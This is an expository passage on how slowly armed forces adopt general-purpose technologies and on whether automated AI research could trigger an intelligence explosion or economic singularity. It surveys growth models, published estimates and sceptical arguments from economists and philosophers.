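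A military drone is more like a submarine than like electricity, since it is one kind of machine with a fairly short list of military jobs. Submarines spread quickly. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Ding and Dafoe set AI apart from drones as the technology that might transform armed forces the way electricity did. Their theory therefore gives no reason to expect drones to spread slowly.

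They expect AI to take a long time to change communications, intelligence, supply and decision-making, perhaps until around the 2050s if it follows electricity's timetable. That date adds electricity's four-decade delay to the AI breakthroughs of the early 2010s, so it is more an analogy than a forecast. They also cite evidence that such delays have become shorter over time. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the roundtable's reviewers, ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Much of the delay with electricity came from a shortage of people who could install and adapt it. If AI can do some of the work of installing and adapting itself, an estimate of the 2050s looks too late.

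### Why armed forces adopt late

Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that an armed force adopting a new technology needs both the money to buy or build it and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates. The US Navy was slow to make such changes for radio, which it could have begun using in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt fully. Radio let superiors on land interfere in decisions that captains at sea had been free to make alone. Senior officers resisted it until Congress, President Wilson and the First World War forced the change.

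Horowitz's second condition, flexibility, is hard to measure in advance, though it is easy to call a navy inflexible once it has failed to adopt something. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics objected to his use of age to measure the flexibility of terrorist groups and argued that size was a better guide.

Career structures cause trouble at lower ranks too. Fiske complained that most people who became good at electrical work in the Navy then left for civilian life. Those who stayed served in a Navy that kept its engineers in a separate corps from the officers who commanded ships, until Congress merged the two in 1899 on the principle that every naval officer should be an engineer in some sense.

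Buying the equipment can take longer than developing it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in July 2026 that the Pentagon's major weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A 12-year programme that delivered in 2026 would have begun in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. The Pentagon has a faster route meant to take five years, but some programmes entered it with technology that was not ready. The US Army has tried three times in eight years to buy augmented-reality headgear for soldiers, and GAO reported in June 2026 that the Army still had nothing operational. These figures describe some of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, but a unit buying small drones with emergency money can move much faster.

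Secrecy slows the spread of a technology more than it slows its invention. The first American spy-satellite programme, Corona, was so secret that for several months the head of the CIA allowed staff to pass on details only by word of mouth. Its first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, photographed more ground than all the U-2 spy-plane flights over the Soviet Union put together. But a general-purpose technology spreads when many users copy and adapt each other's ideas, which they can't do when those ideas are secret.

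Old equipment also holds armed forces back. A warship serves for decades, and its wiring, spare parts and crew training all have to match. Britain's largest warships changed from direct-current to alternating-current generators only after the Second World War, half a century after civilian utilities in the US began the same change. Bayer (2023), in *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI*, describes work by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli that adds supporting infrastructure to the list of things a military needs. For a robot force, that might mean data links, charging points and repair shops.

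Civilian firms have most of these problems too, and many factory owners kept their old shafts and belts for years. But a slow firm can lose its customers to a faster one, while a navy at peace may not find out for a generation that it has fallen behind.

### Military money and wartime urgency

One objection to Ding and Dafoe is that armed forces often fund general-purpose technologies early on, as they did with computers and transistors. Ding and Dafoe accept this but deny that military money is necessary, because steam engines and electricity began commercially. Ruttan agrees about electric power. A *Review article* on Ruttan's book judged its research too casual to support its conclusions, but the point about early funding doesn't depend on the book alone. Early military funding does little damage to Ding and Dafoe's theory, which mainly concerns what happens after a technology leaves the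 laboratory. Ruttan also doubted that defence spending would again produce revolutionary technologies without a major war.

The more serious reply is that war can compress decades of adoption into a few years or months. A writer quoted on the economics site Econlib argues that war brings an urgency governments otherwise lack, and gives the atomic bomb as an example. When the US entered the First World War in April 1917, it had fewer than 300 planes, all second-rate. Three months later, Congress approved $640 million to build 22,500 aircraft engines. The war also ended the US Navy's resistance to radio.

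Russia shows the limits of this reply. It was fighting the same war and had at least as much reason to hurry, but its factories could not make the electrical equipment it had been importing. Britain could build 30,000 planes a year because it already had the industry. War can quickly overcome resistance from admirals and purchasing departments, but creating an electrical industry takes much longer, even in wartime. So in wartime the theory is less reliable about timing than about who gains most.

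### Early use and late transformation

The theory allows for early military use. Russia was early to use mines and radio jamming, and Ding and Dafoe use both examples to show that a military can succeed in a few applications without succeeding across the whole force. Of the four senses of "first", armed forces can be first to pay for a general-purpose technology and first to use it, but the theory suggests they are unlikely to be first to use it at scale or first to change most people's work.

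It is also compatible with Singer's view that armed forces lead only for a while, as Russia's electrical specialists did. The disagreement is about how much war changes during that early phase. The US had thousands of ground robots by about 2008, yet Rossiter and Layton (2024), in *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, still described the revolutionary effect of robots on the battlefield as largely potential. They also place robotics among the many technologies that changed war after developing mainly in the civilian world.

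The evidence against Ding and Dafoe would be stronger if a country with a weak civilian AI industry used AI throughout its military's supply, intelligence and planning before firms in richer countries did the same. A large drone force would not refute them, any more than Russia's submarines do.

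## The case that a singularity is coming

In I. J. Good's version of a singularity, machines only have to take over the design of better machines, so it would not require robots in every army or AI in every office. Much of that design work now happens inside a few AI companies, where AI systems write most of the code. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Progress that would otherwise take years might then take months or less. They call the evidence preliminary. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern machine learning, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

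### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

According to Good, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines than people can. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if each machine is much harder to design than the one before, the improvements can shrink even while the designers get cleverer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but don't reject Good's conclusion. They and other economists have tried to work out when it holds.

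Advocates now base their case on a less capable machine than Good did. His had to beat everyone at everything, whereas Chan and colleagues require only an AI that does AI research as well as an expert, even if it is still bad at other work. They expect AI companies to automate this research before most other work because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work.

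Vernor Vinge's argument was about speed. Animals adapt to new problems through natural selection, which takes many generations. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines that could do this even faster would make the future as different from human history as human history is from the life of animals. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period has passed, but 2030, the latest date in his forecast, is still four years away.

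Ray Kurzweil gave his dates of 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He extends the historical curve of computing power per dollar to estimate when it will pass certain levels. In the 2005 book, he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. The date therefore marks a point on a curve that stays smooth through 2045.

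Kurzweil's curve is still steeper than an ordinary exponential, because he thinks the growth rate itself rises. Although he is the best-known believer in a technological singularity, he thought a mathematical one unlikely. According to Ord, he preferred equations in which growth speeds up for ever but never reaches infinity, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

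Good explains why progress might speed up but gives little reason for his date, while Kurzweil's dates depend on old trends continuing. A better argument would show how the cause of the speedup determines its pace.

### Growth rates have risen before

In a 1993 study of world population from one million BC to 1990, the economist Michael Kremer found that the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size over most of that period. He explained this by proposing that more people have more ideas, everyone can use the same idea at once, and better technology then feeds more people.

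Ord notes that Kremer's equations produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises so fast that the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose a population takes 500 years to double. If its growth rate is proportional to its size, the next doubling takes 250 years and the one after that 125. Any number of further doublings would fit within 1,000 years of the start.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, applied similar arithmetic to computers in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on the faster computers then do all the work of doubling it again. They think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so the next two take six months and three months. In this model, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

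Robin Hanson, another economist, reads the same history as a few sudden jumps. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialized. Growth became nearly 280 times faster at the first jump and 60 times faster at the second. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause.

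Two jumps are very few to generalise from, and the figures for prehistory are rough. Kremer's pattern has also stopped. World population growth has slowed since the 1960s, because people in richer countries have fewer children. Advocates of a singularity reply that AI could restart the pattern. A company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them, without the twenty years it takes to raise a person. The long-run record is good evidence that growth rates can rise a great deal, but it can't show whether AI will make them rise again.

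### The growth equation

The standard model of an intelligence explosion is a single equation:

rate of improvement of A = k × A^r

A measures how capable or efficient AI is. The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r sets how much a better AI speeds up further improvement.

If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles A's yearly gain, so A grows by the same percentage each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the yearly gain, and percentage growth slows. If r is above 1, percentage growth keeps rising, and A becomes infinite at a finite date in the model.

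Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. The table shows A for three values of r.

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | about 148 | infinite |

All three columns start with a growth rate of 50 percent a year. With r at 0.8, the rate has halved by year ten, while with r at 1.2 it has doubled by year five and reached 500 percent by year nine. But after one year the three values of A differ by only about 5 percent. That is less than the error in most measures of AI progress, so anyone living through the first year would find it very hard to tell which column they were in.

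The date at which the model reaches infinity is sensitive to both k and r. Halving k moves it from year 10 to year 20, and so does lowering r from 1.2 to 1.1. A modeller who is confident that r is above 1 can therefore still be badly wrong about when the explosion comes.

The equation must stop applying before the date when it predicts infinity, perhaps because of a physical limit or the months it takes to train each new system, but it can still be useful until then. In the last column, A rises 100,000-fold in nine years. If some limit then stopped it at 100,000, the equation would have been wrong only about the final year. The objection that growth will eventually hit a limit is therefore weak unless the limit is close.

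### Where the exponent comes from

Economists had an equation for research long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones published it in 1995:

rate of improvement of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 1.62 times as much progress, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

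With a fixed number of human researchers, the only exponent on A is 1 − β. This exponent is less than 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so percentage growth slows. In the past, countries and companies made up for this by hiring more researchers.

AI changes the equation because it can supply the labour. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the amount of computing power, C, times the efficiency of the AI running on it, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

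rate of improvement of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the company buys no more chips, C is constant and δ × C^λ is just a number, the k of the simple equation. What remains is A to the power 1 + λ − β, so:

r = 1 + λ − β

The exponent r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, as in the last column of the table. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, r is 0.8.

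When AI becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With λ at 0.7, they do 62 percent more useful research. But ideas are also harder to find after the doubling, so with β at 0.5, the same amount of research produces a growth rate 29 percent lower than before. Together, these effects make growth about 15 percent faster after each doubling. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.7, each doubling would instead slow growth by about 13 percent.

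Because A measures efficiency here, Ord calls the result a labour explosion and doubts that the model represents intelligence at all. In the model, a company gets more and more copies of a researcher who never gets cleverer. Real AI could presumably get cleverer too, so Ord thinks the model may understate what could happen.

Many papers report λ divided by β instead of r, and call it the returns to research effort. The threshold is still 1, but the two values differ. When λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the returns are 1.4 and r is 1.2.

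### Could software do it alone?

In a software-only explosion, AI improves algorithms, training data and code while the stock of chips stays the same. Chan and colleagues focus on this version because it could be fast. A company can use better software in its own research almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

They estimate that if AI reached expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as it does today, a leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers on the computing power it already has. Leading companies now employ thousands. Once AI did all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

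Whether such a workforce would speed up progress for long depends on the returns. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated them from past progress in three areas of AI, and their central figures range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

These returns come from a period when people did the research, and the estimates vary a lot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a central estimate of 1.89 for language models and another team's estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, a value at which progress would fade. Most of the ranges it lists include values both above and below 1.

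Tadepalli, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also objects that the standard model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That seems implausible, as Tadepalli says. A million copies of a mediocre AI might likewise fail to match one strong researcher.

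So Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and follows two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks very quickly while people struggle with the rest, and the human tasks limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency, and a surplus on one can't make up for a shortfall on the other. In Tadepalli's model people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough.

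Tadepalli's central figures give returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. A return of 1.07 means that doubling all the research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed for the process to sustain itself. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range that covers the published evidence, and 49 percent of them produced an explosion.

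Tadepalli warns against reading that as a 49 percent chance of an explosion, because the result depends on which ranges the modeller chooses. The simulations are more useful for showing how much depends on one input, the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress exploded, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so much of the disagreement about a software explosion could stem from differing estimates of a number that AI companies can measure.

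The model also leaves out the chips that companies need for experiments and for training new systems. A shortage of chips for either purpose could stop an explosion even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more productive AI researchers become when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough figure for recent models is 9 percent at most, though they think it is rising.

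The threshold can differ between one company and the whole industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research groups that learn from each other, and finds that the field can feed its own acceleration even when no group could do so alone. An estimate based on one company's internal data could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

### Chips, factories and robots

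A wider kind of explosion includes hardware. AI could design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more chip factories, more power stations and the robots to build them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself:

| Feedback loop | Odds that it is enough alone |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 50% |
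| Better chip technology | about 65% |
| More chip production | about 80% |

These judgements are based on qualitative arguments, but their order makes sense. A second research team may repeat the first team's work, while a second chip factory makes about as many chips as the first. The loop with the best odds is also the slowest, because someone has to build the factories, so a person could reasonably think an eventual explosion likely and a sudden one unlikely.

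The loops can also work together. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this: progress accelerates if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software loop has a strength of 0.6, spending on chips for research adds 0.3, and spending on training chips and data adds 0.2. No loop is strong enough alone, but the total is 1.1, so progress accelerates.

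*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if two kinds of feedback together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. One is technological, as when better software helps people design chips, and the other is economic, as when higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

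The simulation's result depends more on its starting assumption that software research is fully automated than on the 5 percent. That assumption is a large part of what people disagree about, so the six years can't serve as a forecast from today. Davidson and colleagues also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent the explosion as long as automation advances fast enough, which is close to Tadepalli's condition on capability.

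*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes an explosion in which AI research plays no part. In its model, ordinary work produces data, which makes machines better at that work. Each task has its own store of data, because a surgical robot needs different data from a system that builds financial models, though some of it may help with similar tasks. Once machines can do a task more cheaply than people, they take it over and then produce more data.

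With a fixed number of machines, the share of tasks that people do keeps falling, but each halving takes longer than the last. If it halved between year 10 and year 20, for example, the next halving might take until year 40. Some jobs stay with people for a very long time because using machines for them is still too expensive.

The result changes when owners can invest their profits in more machines. Data then makes existing machines more productive and opens up new tasks for them, while investment supplies the machines to do those tasks. Farboodi and colleagues show that output reaches infinity in finite time, even if each extra piece of data helps much less than the one before and machines wear out quickly. Wages stagnate in the long run because workers' data has trained the machines that replace them.

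This is an economic singularity, and it partly answers William Nordhaus, who doubted that information could replace enough of the other things an economy needs. In the Farboodi model, machines need not start as a good substitute for workers across the whole economy, because they become one as automation spreads from task to task. The proof depends on data never losing its value, which seems doubtful for jobs that keep changing. It also shows only that the singularity arrives in "finite time", which could mean ten years or three hundred.

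Physical machines may matter more than self-improving software for this kind of singularity. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, first published in 2023, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise economic growth even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

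If robots could build and power a complete copy of their own factory, including the chips, in two years, output could grow by about 41 percent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent. Growth of 41 percent would easily meet Nordhaus's definition of an economic singularity, but it would stay at that rate as long as each copy took two years, and would keep rising only if the robots or the factories kept improving.

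## The case that no singularity is near

Sceptics about a singularity mostly accept that growth can feed on itself, but doubt that it will do so for long. They have three main reasons, which people often confuse. Research gets harder as it goes on, smarter machines can't speed up some steps, and a new technology can take decades to spread. Harder research is mainly a problem for Good's intelligence explosion, slow diffusion is mainly a problem for an economic singularity, and steps that can't be sped up are a problem for both.

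### Ideas get harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the US. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

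David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, takes another example from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who studied Moore's law. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace took roughly 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad doesn't think AI systems doing research would escape this problem, because good ideas would be hard for them to find too.

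An intelligence explosion also has to last. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad wants very strong evidence for such a claim. Past growth is not enough, because many growth curves eventually flatten. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and in 2019 the UN expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

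The main reply is that advocates already allow for ideas getting harder to find, through the β in Charles Jones's research equation. The chip example supports them. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21 or 22 times, which is roughly a three millionfold increase. If AI had done all the research, and doubling the computing power had doubled the number of AI researchers, their number would also have grown three millionfold, when the work needed only 18 times as many. That assumption is generous, since chip research also needs factories and test equipment, but the eighteenfold fall in research productivity is less damaging to the advocates' case than it sounds.

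The case is much less clear for AI software. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year and that research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. These rates are nearly equal, so Tadepalli's return for efficiency is very close to the threshold of 1. Researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If new ideas become harder to find even slightly faster than they have so far, software alone will not sustain an explosion.

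Thorstad also objects that estimates of this kind measure only one part of a curve. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a small advantage in design ability can produce a huge improvement in what gets designed. His example was Alan Turing, who could design a computer when an average person could design nothing much. Thorstad replies that Turing worked when many easy discoveries remained. Returns measured over a few recent years may also be unrepresentative, including the returns below 1 that a sceptic might measure.

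Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But as Ord points out, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds grow exponentially.

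An S-curve doesn't tell us in advance where growth will level off. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they can't shrink much further. Ord lists other possible ceilings, including the best performance any neural network could reach and the lack of training data for some skills. An intelligence explosion could stall at one of these ceilings, far below the limits of intelligence itself. That point could still be far above human level, but neither writer has a way to tell whether it would be.

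### When nine-tenths of the work takes no time

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI cuts 90 days of it to almost nothing. The other 10 days remain, so the project can run at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / m)

Here p is the share of the time that AI speeds up, and m is how many times faster that part becomes.

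| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | In no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up tasks that take 90 percent of the time, going from 10 to 100 times faster on those tasks doesn't even double the overall speed. Raising the share from 90 to 99 percent increases overall speed far more, provided the AI is already very fast.

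Laboratory science and construction involve a lot of work that a chatbot can't do. The next table uses invented figures for a biology experiment and an office building. It assumes that robots do the physical work three times as fast as people, mostly because they work through the night.

| Days (invented figures) | Experiment | Office building |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, analysis and paperwork | 30 | 200 |
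| Physical work | 10 | 300 |
| Waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set | 20 | 100 |
| **Total today** | **60** | **600** |
| Total if AI does the desk work in no time | 30 | 400 |
| Total if robots also do the physical work | 23 | 200 |

AI alone makes the experiment twice as fast and construction of the building 1.5 times as fast. With robots as well, the experiment is 2.6 times as fast and construction 3 times as fast. The remaining time is mostly taken up by chemical and biological processes, which robots can't speed up. But robots can run a hundred experiments in parallel, so a research programme may speed up a great deal even if no single experiment does. Good simulations could also make some experiments unnecessary.

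All this assumes robots that can do the work. An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) cited a 2017 Silicon Valley prediction that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within 18 months. Nine years later, that has not happened, and California still has a housing crisis.

### Weak links in the whole economy

An economy can adjust more easily than a single project, because people can leave the automated jobs and help with the slow ones. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, still expect the slow jobs to hold it back. The two Stanford economists treat tasks as weak links, so that a surplus of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another. If machines do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by:

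(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Those tasks account for a share s of GDP. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, infinite output of a single task would make GDP infinite.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
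| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in their main calculations and report a gain of 18 percent, though the formula gives 19. At that value, automating half of all paid work, roughly everything people do at a computer, would add about as much as nine years of ordinary growth. But the gain depends heavily on σ. According to Tadepalli, other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, which would raise the gain to between 50 and about 125 percent.

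The formula leaves out machines taking over more tasks each year. When Jones and Tonetti add this and automated research, growth accelerates slowly. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

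Even in that fast version, growth explodes only once the last weak links are automated. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. They expect people to keep some jobs for decades at least, such as teaching kindergarten or caring for people with dementia. Aghion, Jones and Jones similarly concluded in 2019 that bottlenecks could restrain growth, but that growth could still explode if AI automated all production and all research.

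The slow version is less sceptical than it looks, because growth still rises toward 19 percent a year, though over a very long time. The historical evidence behind it is also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each industry and when, which they call a "heroic" step. They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

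Capable robots would loosen this limit as well. All paid work, mental and physical, accounts for about two-thirds of GDP. With σ at 0.3, machines that did all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by about 60 percent at once. Only machines would then be scarce, and robots could build more of them, at which point growth in the Jones and Tonetti model becomes explosive.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. Much of the disagreement is also about timing. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blogger who had heard Jones speak expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because the blogger thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. The model can't be used to settle this, because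 its dates depend on how quickly machines improve.

Weak links are a better reason to doubt explosive growth than to doubt that AI is dangerous. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link is enough to break a chain. An AI that excels only at software could add little to GDP and still help someone hack the financial system.

### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. The change could still be enormous, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Their argument doesn't depend on AI running out of ideas. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion, a scheme that draws partly on Jeffrey Ding's work on great powers. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, gives an example from law.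 Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting most firms to use the tool is diffusion.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in a newsletter that is also called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that trying a chatbot is not the same as reorganising work around it. They also noted that ChatGPT, often cited for gaining 100 million users in about two months, apparently took another year to reach 200 million. In an American survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

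One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow adoption also shows that use can rise quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Part of the barrier seems to have been that users had to choose the model from a menu, which few did.

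Better evidence comes from a 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 by one of their opponents, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but he mostly got the direction of its effects on society wrong, as he has conceded. Predicting AI's capabilities is evidently not enough to predict how people will use it.

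The slow diffusion of AI through the economy is a strong objection to a sudden economic singularity. It is a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that building powerful AI also has external bottlenecks, which a better technical design can't remove. The question is then how much chips, experiments and data limit AI research.

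They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so that judgement now looks less reliable. Their account of hospitals and air traffic control has held up better.

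### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The simple growth equation allows nothing between exponential growth and a curve that reaches infinity on some date. Ord shows that this is a quirk of the equation. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log A instead of a power of A. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so the number of zeros in A doubles at regular intervals. If A starts at 10 and its zeros double every year, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and a 1 with 16 zeros after four. A eventually outgrows any exponential, yet it is finite on every date.

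Growth could follow this pattern if A were the number of AI researchers and they helped each other a little, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A. Ord finds that this is a narrow case in the usual equations, and even a slight rise in the difficulty of finding new ideas could prevent it.

The case against a near singularity is no longer narrow once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, but someone has to train a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If a round always takes at least a month, a year contains at most 12 rounds. Each round makes AI better by some finite amount, and 12 finite steps can't add up to infinity, however large they are.

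A true vertical asymptote, the date at which the curve turns straight upwards, therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to stay finite. In both columns of the table, the first round takes a year. In one column, each round takes half as long as the one before. In the other, the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on.

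| Rounds completed | Years needed if each round halves | Years needed if rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 14.4 |

If each round takes half as long as the one before, as the doublings did in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and A reaches infinity even if every round adds the same small amount. On the slower schedule, a million rounds take 14 years and infinitely many would take forever, so A stays finite on every date, even if each round multiplies it by a very large number.

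Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines may take decades, and developing better training methods takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those gains would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the research, settle into a much faster exponential once generations could get no shorter, and then level off, forming an S-curve.

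If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the standard equation would suggest that it was approaching infinity, but the same figures also fit growth that never reaches infinity. No measurement over a limited period can settle which is happening, so Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

The result rules out a literal, mathematical singularity and any forecast date that depends on a curve reaching infinity. Good's intelligence explosion remains possible because it doesn't require anything to become infinite. Very fast progress doesn't require a curve of any special shape either. Ord notes that if AI made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. That speedup would still be possible with a bottleneck that takes up a tenth of the time.

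## Did military money start the technologies civilians now use?

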